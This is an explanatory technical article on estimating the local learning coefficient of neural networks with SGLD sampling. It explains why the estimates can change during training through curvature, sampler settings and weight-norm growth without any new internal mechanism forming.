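# Why estimates of the local learning coefficient change during training without a new mechanism

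## What is a local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated during training?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss function around one particular setting of the network's weights. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts. Training changes the weights in steps to lower the loss. The loss landscape is the surface you get by treating the loss at each setting of the weights as a height. At some points on this surface, almost any change to the weights raises the loss, while at others many of the weights can change, alone or together, and the loss stays practically the same. The landscape is degenerate at points of the second kind, and the more degenerate it is, the lower the LLC.

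The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined this local version of Watanabe's coefficient and tested a way to estimate it on networks of up to 100 million weights. Researchers now estimate it at many checkpoints (sets of weights saved during training), plot the results as a curve, and interpret rises and falls as signs that some internal structure has formed or dissolved. How reliable this interpretation is depends on what else can change the estimates.

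### Counting the nearby weights with low loss

Take a setting of the weights, w₀, at which the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the points in the ball whose loss is at most ε above L(w₀). As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and Watanabe's theory gives the form in which it does so:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m equals 1, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. Lau and colleagues also explain λ in terms of bits. If you halve a tolerance ε that is already small, you need about λ more bits to locate the acceptable weights.

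With a single weight w, you can work out λ by hand. Suppose the loss is a·w², where a is positive. It stays within ε as long as w lies between −√(ε/a) and +√(ε/a), an interval of length 2√(ε/a). If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the interval becomes 100 times shorter. Since 100 is the square root of 10,000, λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the same reduction in ε makes it only 10 times shorter, and λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval doesn't shrink, and λ is 0.

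The steepness a affects only the constant c. Raising a from 1 to 100 makes the interval ten times shorter at every ε, but the interval still shrinks 100-fold when ε shrinks 10,000-fold. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* against thinking of the LLC as the broadness of a basin.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A loss that is quadratic in all d weights has an LLC of d/2, half the number of parameters, which is why people sometimes describe the LLC as an effective parameter count. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a co-author of both papers, gave Filan the example of a loss with ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares. Two variables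 are free, so the LLC is 8/2 = 4. The contributions don't simply add when weights multiply each other. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, not only at the origin, and its LLC at the origin is 1/4, the smaller of the two separate values.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates doesn't change the LLC, so two ways of writing down essentially the same model have the same value. But the proof depends on the limit as ε goes to zero. The volume at any fixed ε does change with the coordinates, and every estimate on a real network is made at some fixed scale.

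### From a volume to an estimate

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of three million dimensions. Lau and colleagues take a detour through Bayesian statistics, where the quantity of interest is the free energy of a neighbourhood: minus the logarithm of the total probability weight that n data points give to it. For large n the free energy grows like n·L(w₀) + λ·log n, where L is now the average loss on the n data points. Watanabe had shown that you can get the same two leading terms by sampling weights at a suitable "temperature" and averaging n·L over the samples. Subtract n·L(w₀), divide by log n, and λ is what remains. Written out, the estimate is

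λ̂ = nβ · [mean sampled loss − L(w₀)], with β = 1/log n

The factor nβ is the inverse temperature, and L(w₀), the loss at the checkpoint, is the reference loss. The samples come from a localized distribution,

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

which favours weights with a low loss and also weights close to the checkpoint. The localization strength γ sets how strong the second preference is. It replaces the ball from the definition, which would be awkward to enforce in a sampler.

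The single quadratic weight, with L = a·w², is a good check on the estimate. If γ is small enough to ignore, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβa). The mean sampled loss is a times that variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, so the steepness a again cancels. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. If γ is too large to ignore, the cancellation is no longer exact, and a direction with much less curvature than γ divided by nβ (the curvature threshold) contributes little to the estimate.

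To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is a noisy relative of ordinary training. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [ −nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w₀ − w) ] + noise

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data (a mini-batch), and the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. The mean sampled loss is the average loss along this walk. To save computation, both papers reuse the mini-batch losses that the sampler has already computed instead of evaluating the full dataset at each step.

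The step size, the penalty strength γ and the inverse temperature nβ all have to be chosen, and a poor choice of any of them can distort the estimate. In the experience of Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler has not spread out enough by the time it stops, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, sampling becomes numerically unstable, and the estimate is too high or diverges. When γ is too weak, the sampler can move to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. When γ is too strong, it outweighs the gradient, so the samples reflect the penalty more than the loss landscape. The inverse temperature sets the range of loss that the sampler explores, and a lower nβ lets it reach points of higher loss in the basin.

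In theory, nβ should equal n/log n, where n is the number of training samples. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical because a large n forces a tiny step size, so they replaced n with the batch size. For their language model, a batch size of 100 gives nβ = 21.7, whereas setting n to the five million training samples would have given about 324,000. For their second model they list 66.7, although the batch-size rule would give about 148. These choices are acceptable because the estimator still returns a number that responds to the local geometry, but they put the estimate far from the limit in which the LLC is defined.

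### Two conditions, and what happens at a checkpoint

The theory requires the loss to be a negative log likelihood averaged over independent examples, and w₀ to be a local minimum of that loss. The negative log likelihood of an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it.

The loss in Hoogland and colleagues' experiments doesn't quite meet the likelihood condition, because it averages over overlapping beginnings of the same sequence, which are not independent. To check whether this matters, they built a proper likelihood for one of their two models. The checkpoints ranked in the same order and the estimates were nearly identical, except at the final checkpoint, where their usual loss gave a larger estimate. Failing to meet the condition exactly therefore seems fairly harmless, at least in that model.

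The requirement that the weights be at a local minimum is a much bigger problem. At most checkpoints the loss can still be reduced by further training, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their typical checkpoint violates the condition. They find it surprising that the procedure works there, since one would expect the sampler to move toward lower loss. They report that a large enough γ gives stable estimates throughout training. They speculate that the estimator might be returning the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point, but they leave the question open.

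*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) takes the stricter view that, away from a local minimum, the number is "a finite-scale response rather than an LLC estimate". The argument rests on the extreme case of a loss that is a straight slope with no curvature. The sampler settles somewhat downhill of the checkpoint, so the mean sampled loss is lower than the reference loss and the estimate is negative, which an LLC can't be. The estimate's size depends on the steepness of the slope and on the sampler's settings.

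Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity and are the only realistic networks for which mathematicians know the true learning coefficient. The estimates followed the true values closely, even at minima found by ordinary training. No such check exists for language models. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for those models are most likely wrong, and that he and his colleagues have more confidence in the changes. The changes are more reliable than the values only if the error stays roughly the same from one checkpoint to the next.

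### Two networks, ten stages

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate during the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, components that let the network draw on earlier positions in a text. It learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on text from the Pile, a large public collection. Training took 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

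The other network has about 50,000 parameters and solves regression problems. Each problem has a hidden vector of four numbers. The network sees up to eight example inputs with noisy outputs based on this vector, and has to predict the output for a new input. The hidden vector is different every time, so the network can't memorize it and has to work it out from the examples, which is called in-context learning. This network trained for 500,000 steps without weight decay, and its learning rate rose linearly for the first half of the run and fell for the second.

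To divide each run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of LLC estimates, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a boundary at each plateau, where the slope was zero or nearly zero. They used no other criterion. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the threshold for "nearly zero", though repeated training runs gave similar divisions. The method found five stages for each of the two networks.

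| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from pairs of adjacent tokens |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning |
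| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on unusually large inputs; weights collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

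For each stage they then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure. In LM1 the language model learned bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another. By the end of the stage, its predictions were within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible from the current token alone. During LM2 it began to depend on its positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Setting this embedding to zero made no difference before LM2 but raised the loss afterwards. The model also got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens (n-grams).

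The induction circuit, probably the best-known mechanism in small language models, forms during stages LM3 and LM4. It combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head in the second layer uses that head's output to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model complete the name the next time. The previous-token heads strengthened over both stages, and the induction heads strengthened in LM4. During LM4, the model also became better at predicting late tokens in a text relative to early ones.

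At first the regression model answered zero every time, the obvious guess when you know nothing about the hidden vector. It acquired in-context learning in LR2. In LR3 and LR4 it improved slightly on typical inputs but got worse on much larger ones. Meanwhile, a large share of the weights in its last normalization layer went to zero, along with weights in the output layer that follows it. In LR4, weights in earlier normalization layers went to zero too. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse of the weights explains part of the fall in the estimate.

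The table shows that the language model's estimate rose by about 58 over the whole run, and about 49 of that came in the first two stages. LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit formed, together added only 7. The regression model's estimate fell by 56 over LR3 and LR4, a third of its earlier gain, while the loss hardly changed. Its rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than the standard deviation of repeated estimates on that model, which was 4.2. The language model's estimate also dipped during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interaction between heads may be involved. In a one-layer language model that they trained for comparison, the estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, and they did not look closely into why.

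In the abstract, they claim only "suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked in transformers". They describe stages and structural changes as coinciding, and leave it to future work to establish that one causes the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly calls the evidence "largely retrospective", since researchers have matched transitions to known events after training and have not yet predicted one in advance.

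### Three kinds of cause

Training changes more than a network's heads and circuits. The weight norm, which is the Euclidean length of the weight vector of the whole model or of one layer, can grow or shrink. A normalization layer shifts and rescales its input activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each component by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The learning rate may rise gradually at the start of training, which is called warmup, and fall gradually later, which is called decay. Any of these might affect the curve of local learning coefficient estimates, and this can happen in three ways.

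**The estimate can change while the LLC stays the same.** The loss a·w² has an LLC of 1/2 for every positive a. But with the penalty γ, the estimate is close to 0 when a is very small and rises towards 1/2 as a increases. If a network's loss only became steeper in many directions, its estimated LLC would rise without any change in its true LLC.

**The LLC can change while the function the network computes stays the same.** A toy network with five weights multiplies four inputs by v₁ to v₄, adds the results and multiplies the sum by g. If the correct answer is always zero and the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is g²·(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + v₄²). Near the point where g = 1 and every v is 0, the loss behaves like a sum of four squares, so the LLC is 2. Suppose g then falls to 0, and after that v₁ rises to 1. The output and the loss stay at zero throughout, but at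 the end the loss behaves like g² alone, so the LLC is 1/2. The collapse of the normalization layer's learned weights in the regression model is similar, with those weights in the role of g. Hoogland and colleagues argue that such a collapse can increase degeneracy without changing the function that the network computes. They add that the argument strictly requires the weights to reach exactly zero, and in practice the weights only come close.

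The estimate can change because a mechanism appears or disappears. A mechanism is a computation inside the network that someone can identify and show to produce part of the network's behaviour, such as the induction circuit. Researchers hope to detect these events when they plot the estimate over training. A change in the estimate is non-mechanistic if no mechanism appears or disappears.

More than one of these causes can act in the same stretch of training. In LR3 and LR4, the regression model's behaviour on large inputs changed, so its computation changed slightly. Its normalization weights also collapsed, which could lower the LLC by itself. Weights that shrink towards zero also change the curvature of the region being sampled while γ and nβ stay fixed, so part of the estimate's fall of 56 may not reflect a fall in the LLC.

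## Why can the estimate move when the LLC does not?

The LLC is defined in a limit that no sampler reaches. If the loss is exactly quadratic, you can calculate how the step size, the temperature and the penalty each affect the estimate.

### A soft count of directions

Suppose the checkpoint w₀ is a minimum and the loss around it is quadratic. You can then choose perpendicular directions in weight space so that the loss has one separate term for each:

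L(w) = L(w₀) + ½·(h₁·x₁² + h₂·x₂² + … + h_d·x_d²)

Here x_i is the distance from the checkpoint along direction i, and h_i is the curvature in that direction, which means the second derivative of the loss. (The loss a·w² has a curvature of 2a.) In the localized distribution, the exponent for direction i is −½·(nβ·h_i + γ)·x_i², so the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβ·h_i + γ). On average, the direction adds ½·h_i times this variance to the loss. Multiply by nβ, add up the directions, and the estimate is

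λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβ·h_i / (nβ·h_i + γ)

If every curvature h_i is positive, the LLC is d/2, however large or small the curvatures are. The estimate agrees with it only if γ is negligible next to every nβ·h_i. Otherwise the estimate is a soft count, in which each direction contributes between 0 and 1/2 depending on how its curvature compares with the curvature threshold γ/(nβ). A direction whose curvature is ten times the threshold contributes 0.45, one at the threshold contributes 1/4, and one at a tenth of the threshold contributes 0.045.

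For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues set γ to 100 and nβ to 21.7, so the threshold is about 4.6. For the regression model, they set γ to 13.3 and nβ to 66.7, so the threshold is about 0.2. A direction with curvature 1 adds 1/2 to the LLC of either model, but it adds only 0.09 to the language model's estimate and 0.42 to the regression model's.

Both thresholds could be off by a factor of two. Hoogland and colleagues state a distribution with the penalty (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖². Sampling from it requires an SGLD step with a pull of strength γ, as in the original version by Lau and colleagues, but Hoogland and colleagues print a step with γ/2 (and reversed signs, evidently a misprint). If their code follows the printed step, the effective γ is half the stated one and the thresholds are about 2.3 and 0.1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024)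 has the same factor-of-two mismatch. It gives the penalty without the ½, which requires a pull of 2γ, but its printed step has only γ. A constant factor can't create a trend within one training run, but it matters when comparing thresholds between papers or with a measured curvature.

Changes in relatively few directions can move the soft count. If 930 of the language model's 3 million directions had curvature 1 and that curvature doubled, each direction's contribution would go from 0.089 to 0.151. The estimate would rise by 58, as much as it did over the whole training run, while the LLC would stay the same. This is only an illustration, since the language model's actual curvatures are unknown.

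Curvature may still have moved the estimate in the regression model, even though Hoogland and colleagues found no consistent link between the two. They tracked the largest curvature and the trace, which is the sum of all the curvatures. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the estimate went on falling. But they also point out that the steepest directions dominate both statistics. In the soft count, a steep direction can't contribute more than 1/2, and the directions near the threshold matter most. Suppose that, at the regression model's settings, one direction's curvature falls from 100 to 50 while 100 others rise from 0.02 to 0.2. The trace falls by 32 and the largest curvature halves, yet the estimate rises by about 20. To rule out curvature as a cause, you'd need to know how many directions lie near the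 threshold.

If nearly all the directions are far below the threshold, the soft count is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures. Lau and colleagues distinguish their estimator from an older measure of flatness, the average rise in loss when you add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights, which is about ½σ² times the trace. They argue that the samples around a degenerate minimum are not Gaussian. When the penalty dominates, however, the samples are approximately Gaussian with variance 1/γ, and the two measures differ only by the factor nβ.

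At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, the slope adds another term to the formula, and some curvatures can be negative. At the language model's settings, a curvature of −2.3 contributes about −1/2 to the estimate. At −4.6 the formula breaks down because the penalty can no longer confine the sampler. As Cai notes, the real loss may still confine it, but the quadratic approximation can't describe how.

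### Long steps in steep directions

The soft count assumes that the samples come exactly from the localized distribution. With SGLD this is true only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Noise aside, one step along a quadratic direction takes the sampler a fixed fraction s of the way back to the checkpoint, where s = (η/2)·(nβ·h + γ). The step leaves 1 − s of the old displacement and adds noise of variance η. In the long run the variance v must therefore satisfy v = (1 − s)²·v + η, which gives v = η/(s·(2 − s)). If γ is negligible, the direction contributes

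1/(2 − s)

to the estimate instead of 1/2. Cai multiplies the gradient by η instead of η/2 and doubles the noise variance to match. In that notation s is η·nβ·h, and the contribution is 1/(2 − η·nβ·h).

Steeper directions have a larger s, so they contribute too much to the estimate. A direction contributes 1 at s = 1 and 10 at s = 1.9. Once s reaches 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands at least as far away on the other side, so the chain diverges.

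Cai checked this on the loss u², which has a curvature of 2. With η·nβ at 0.05, the formula gives 0.5263, and the simulated chains gave 0.5275 on average. With η·nβ at 0.10, the formula gives 0.5556 and the chains gave 0.5549. Doubling the step size added about 0.03 to the estimate for a single direction, although the LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

With both effects included, a direction contributes nβ·h/(nβ·h + γ) divided by (2 − s). The table applies this formula to the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, who used step sizes of 0.001 for the language model and 0.0003 for the regression model.

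| Curvature | Contribution to the LLC | To the estimate, language model settings | To the estimate, regression model settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | diverges | diverges |

The contribution is close to 1/2 only for curvatures well inside the window between the threshold and divergence. This window runs from 4.6 to about 180 for the language model and from 0.2 to about 200 for the regression model. The ratio of its upper end to its lower end is about 4/(ηγ), which is 40 for the language model and 1,000 for the regression model. This ratio doesn't depend on nβ, so raising nβ only moves the window towards smaller curvatures. Reducing η or γ increases the ratio, but the sampler needs about 2/(ηγ) steps to settle in a flat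 direction, so a ratio ten times larger requires chains about ten times longer.

Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings with a grid search and checked them on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that behave well at the end of training can diverge earlier. They then used the same settings for the whole run, so the window stayed fixed while training changed the curvatures.

The best evidence that SGLD is accurate comes from much lower thresholds. Furman and Lau compared it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which removes the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each proposed move. On a small network with two hidden layers, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The SGLD runs had γ = 1, a step size of 0.00001 and the inverse temperature that the theory prescribes. With 100,000 examples, these settings give a threshold of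 about 0.0001, roughly 40,000 times lower than for the language model. The agreement is reassuring about the sampler, but it doesn't show how close an estimate with a threshold of 4.6 comes to the LLC.

### Chains that never feel the penalty

Everything so far assumes that the chain runs long enough to settle. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) documents a case in which it doesn't. Its appendix records the size of each term in the SGLD step, starting from a late checkpoint. At the documented settings, the gradient term was typically about 100,000 times smaller than the noise, and the pull of the penalty was smaller still. The chains simply diffused. Their median distance from the starting point was 4.76 times the typical size of the weights, compared with 0.078 in a control with a very strong γ. (The paper uses a separate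 protocol for its equilibrium measurements.)

If the loss is roughly quadratic over the distance such a chain covers, you can calculate what the chain measures. Its variance in each direction grows by η per step, regardless of the curvature, and averages about ηS/2 over S steps. A direction with curvature h then contributes nβ·h·ηS/4, which is proportional to the curvature and is not capped at 1/2. The soft count gives the same result for weak curvatures if you replace γ with 2/(ηS), so the chain's length, rather than the penalty, limits how far it spreads. With the figures in the appendix, this value is about 40,000 times the nominal γ. Any change in curvature during training would directly affect an estimate made this way.

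### Why degenerate minima converge slowly

As nβ grows, each quadratic direction's contribution to the estimate quickly approaches 1/2. With γ = 1, h = 1 and nβ = 10,000, it is 0.00005 below that limit, assuming small steps. At degenerate minima, which are the reason for using the LLC, the estimate can need a much larger nβ to converge.

The loss u²·v² has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin and a multiplicity of 2. It is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with long arms. At a distance u along one arm, the loss is quadratic in v with curvature 2u². The soft count therefore applies to v, which contributes nearly 1/2 far out along the arm, where 2u² is well above the threshold, and almost nothing near the crossing. The estimate averages this contribution over the values of u that the sampler visits. For u between about √(γ/(2nβ)) and 1/√γ, the samples are spread evenly over orders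 of magnitude, with about as many between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. The number of orders of magnitude in this range grows only logarithmically with nβ, so the share of samples near the crossing shrinks very slowly as nβ increases.

Cai solves this case exactly for a penalty centred on the origin. When γ²/(8nβ) is small, the result is approximately

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16·nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

The estimate depends on the temperature and the localization through the logarithm of nβ/γ², so multiplying γ by 10 has the same effect as dividing nβ by 100. With γ = 1, the estimate is 0.41 when nβ is 10,000 and 0.45 when nβ is 100 million. It reaches 0.49 only when nβ is about 3 × 10⁴².

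The approximation doesn't hold at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, but the exact formula does. At the crossing, where the LLC is 1/2, the formula gives an estimate of 0.13 with the regression model's settings and 0.002 with the language model's. Suppose training moves a checkpoint from the crossing to u = 1, v = 0. A toy network that computes u·v has zero output and zero loss at both points, and the LLC is 1/2 at both. But with the language model's settings, the estimate rises from 0.002 to about 0.15, because the loss now has a curvature of 2 in the v direction.

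Cai also ran chains on this loss, with the penalty centred slightly away from the origin and nβ at 10,000. Changing only the step size moved the average estimate from 0.30 at η·nβ = 0.001 to 0.57 at η·nβ = 1, although separate runs varied widely. Weakening γ from 1 to 0.0004 left the estimate close to 0.39. Cai warns against reading this as convergence, since the exact value still depends on γ. For a penalty centred on the origin, the exact value would rise from 0.41 to 0.46. The estimate probably levelled off because the chains were too short. In 100,000 steps of Cai's size, the noise alone carries the sampler a distance of about 1, but the weakest penalties only begin to matter at distances of 5 to 50. An estimate may therefore stop responding to γ because the sampler hasn't travelled far enough.

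Dataset size also enters through a slowly growing logarithm. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) studies three estimators of Watanabe's original, global coefficient, including one that Takio and Suzuki propose. All three approach the true value as the number of data points n grows, with an error of order 1/√(log n). Halving the error requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory of the localized version is also incomplete, because Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient defined with the penalty equals the LLC, and they leave the exact conditions on γ to future work.

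### What this means for a curve over training

Anything that changes the curvature of the loss, such as rescaling the weights, can change the estimate when γ, nβ and η are fixed. The estimate changes little if a direction well inside the window becomes twice as steep, or if a handful of directions far below the threshold do. It changes most when many of the affected directions lie near the threshold, or when a few come close to divergence.

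You can test for uniform steepening by repeating the estimate at two checkpoints over a range of γ. If every curvature has grown by the same factor c between them, multiplying γ by c at the later checkpoint must give the earlier estimate, because the soft count depends only on the ratio of nβ·h to γ. (You also have to divide η by c to keep the step-size error the same.) If you plot the estimate against the logarithm of γ, the later curve is then the earlier one shifted sideways. If the curve's shape has changed, uniform steepening can't be the whole explanation, though uneven steepening still could be.

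This test can't settle the question if the curve is a straight line, because a straight line shifted sideways looks the same as one shifted up. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports something close to this. When only the sampler was varied on a single trained model, the relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear at several step sizes. The soft count would give a straight line if the curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, since every tenfold increase in γ would push the same number of directions below the threshold. Doubling every curvature would then raise the estimate by the same amount at every γ. A rise that persists across all the values of γ you try therefore doesn't prove that the LLC has risen.

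### Complexity at a chosen scale

One could still defend the curves by arguing that a fixed scale is a legitimate choice. In the limit that defines the LLC, a direction with a curvature of one billionth counts as much as one with a curvature of 10, although no realistic dataset could distinguish the first from a flat direction. Hoogland and colleagues describe the inverse temperature as a multiplier that adjusts the effective size of the dataset. On that reading, nβ·h measures how tightly the data fix a direction, and γ measures how tightly the penalty does. The soft count is then roughly half the number of directions that the data fix more tightly than the penalty does. That is a reasonable definition of complexity, and it may be closer than the LLC to what people want to know about a trained network.

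Cai takes this position, treating the localization radius (1/√γ) as part of what the probe measures instead of a source of error. Cai recommends repeating the measurement at several radii and does so at four for small image classifiers. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) similarly studies how the inverse temperature affects the estimate. Researchers who take this view should report γ, nβ and η with every curve, because the estimate has no fixed meaning without them.

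Reading the estimate as a measurement at a fixed scale is reasonable, but it loses some of the LLC's advantages. The LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and its exact values are known for deep linear networks, but neither property carries over to a fixed scale. A rise in the estimate means that more directions have become steep enough to count at the chosen settings. A new circuit could cause that, but so could a change in an old circuit's weights that makes the same loss steeper.

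## Does growth of the weights change the estimate?

Weights can grow or shrink a lot during training without changing the function the network computes. This can happen when a normalization layer cancels the change, or when one layer grows and the next shrinks to match. In both cases the LLC stays the same but the curvatures change, so the estimate can change too. Growth before a normalization layer lowers the estimate, and a growing imbalance between two layers raises it.

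### Weights that feed a normalization layer

A normalization layer divides its inputs by their spread. If you double all the weights and biases that produce those inputs, the spread also doubles, so the layer's output stays the same. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the spread, which matters only when the inputs are very small.) If w is the vector of these weights and biases, the loss depends on the direction of w but not its length. These weights are called scale-invariant, because L(c·w) = L(w) for every positive c.

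Suppose that moving a distance x away from w raises the loss by ½·h·x². If you start from c·w instead, you have to move c times as far to get the same effect. So ½·h′·(c·x)² must equal ½·h·x², which gives

h′ = h / c²

Doubling the weights divides every curvature by four. If γ and nβ stay fixed, the contribution of a direction that started at the curvature threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10. For a direction that started at ten times the threshold, it falls only from 0.45 to 0.36, and for one that started at a tenth of the threshold, it falls from 0.045 to 0.012.

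For example, the loss 1 − w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the direction of the vector (w₁, w₂). At the point (r, 0), the curvature is 1/r² in the w₂ direction and zero in the w₁ direction, and the LLC is 1/2 for every r. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their regression model, the estimate falls from 0.42 at r = 1 to 0.28 at r = 2. With their language model settings, it falls from 0.089 to 0.026.

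In a transformer, several layers usually add their outputs together before a normalization layer rescales the sum. If only one layer's output grows, the sum changes direction, which changes the function. The invariance is exact only when all the outputs grow by the same factor.

### Layers that trade scale

The simplest two-layer network has one weight in each layer and multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the correct output equals the input and the inputs have variance 1, the loss is ½·(w₁·w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero at every point (a, 1/a), and these points form a curved valley.

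At such a point, a small step (x₁, x₂) changes the product w₁·w₂ by about x₁/a + a·x₂. The steepest direction is the one that runs straight across the valley, and the curvature there is

h = a² + 1/a²

Along the valley, the curvature is zero. With a threshold of 4.6, the estimate is about 0.15 at a = 1, where h is 2, and about 0.33 at a = 3, where h is 9.1. The network computes the same function at both points, and the LLC is 1/2 at both.

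The squared weight norm at (a, 1/a) is also a² + 1/a², so in this example the estimate rises whenever the norm does.

Larger networks have many such valleys. A ReLU hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so you can multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. You can rescale the query and key matrices of an attention head in the same way, because the attention scores depend only on their product. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks whose hidden units square their inputs, so if you multiply the incoming weights by c, you have to divide the outgoing weights by c².

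### Why a change of coordinates matters to the sampler

Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. This is because, near the checkpoint, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies every small volume by a factor between two positive constants. It can therefore change the constant c in V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ but not the exponent λ.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proves a version that also allows fewer new coordinates than old ones, provided that the loss depends only on the new ones and the map has full rank at the checkpoint. This version applies to the valley example, where the map from (w₁, w₂) to z = w₁·w₂ has full rank throughout the valley. In terms of z, the loss is ½·(z − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2 at every point in the valley.

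The estimate can change with the units of the weights because its penalty is isotropic, meaning it treats a step of a given length the same in every direction. If you record a weight in new units, so that u = 10·w, a curvature of 4.6 becomes 0.046. A sampler that applies the same γ to u lets the weight move only a tenth as far in the old units. For a curvature at the language model's threshold, the contribution to the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.005.

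Growth of the weights during training has a similar effect, because the penalty's unit of length becomes smaller relative to the weights.

### What sets the size of the weights

Weight decay and the learning rate largely determine how big scale-invariant weights get. Write ρ for the learning rate, κ for the weight decay and g for the gradient on a mini-batch. A step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is then

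w ← (1 − ρκ)·w − ρ·g

The loss doesn't change when a scale-invariant vector gets longer, so g is perpendicular to w. It also gets smaller as w gets longer, with length G/‖w‖, where G is the length it would have at norm 1. A perpendicular step always makes a vector slightly longer. By Pythagoras, each step adds ρ²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, while the decay removes about 2ρκ‖w‖². The two balance when

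‖w‖⁴ = ρG² / (2κ)

Quadrupling the learning rate therefore raises the steady norm by a factor of √2 and halves the curvatures, if G stays the same. Quadrupling the weight decay does the opposite. The norm approaches its steady value over roughly 1/(4ρκ) steps, so it can still change long after the loss has levelled off. Without weight decay there is no steady value, and ‖w‖⁴ grows by 2ρ²G² at every step.

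Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW divide each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the length of the gradient has little effect on the size of the step. If each of d weights moves by about the learning rate ρ per step, in a direction unrelated to w, growth balances weight decay, with coefficient κ, at ‖w‖² = ρd/(2κ). Doubling the learning rate then doubles ‖w‖², which is enough to halve the curvatures.

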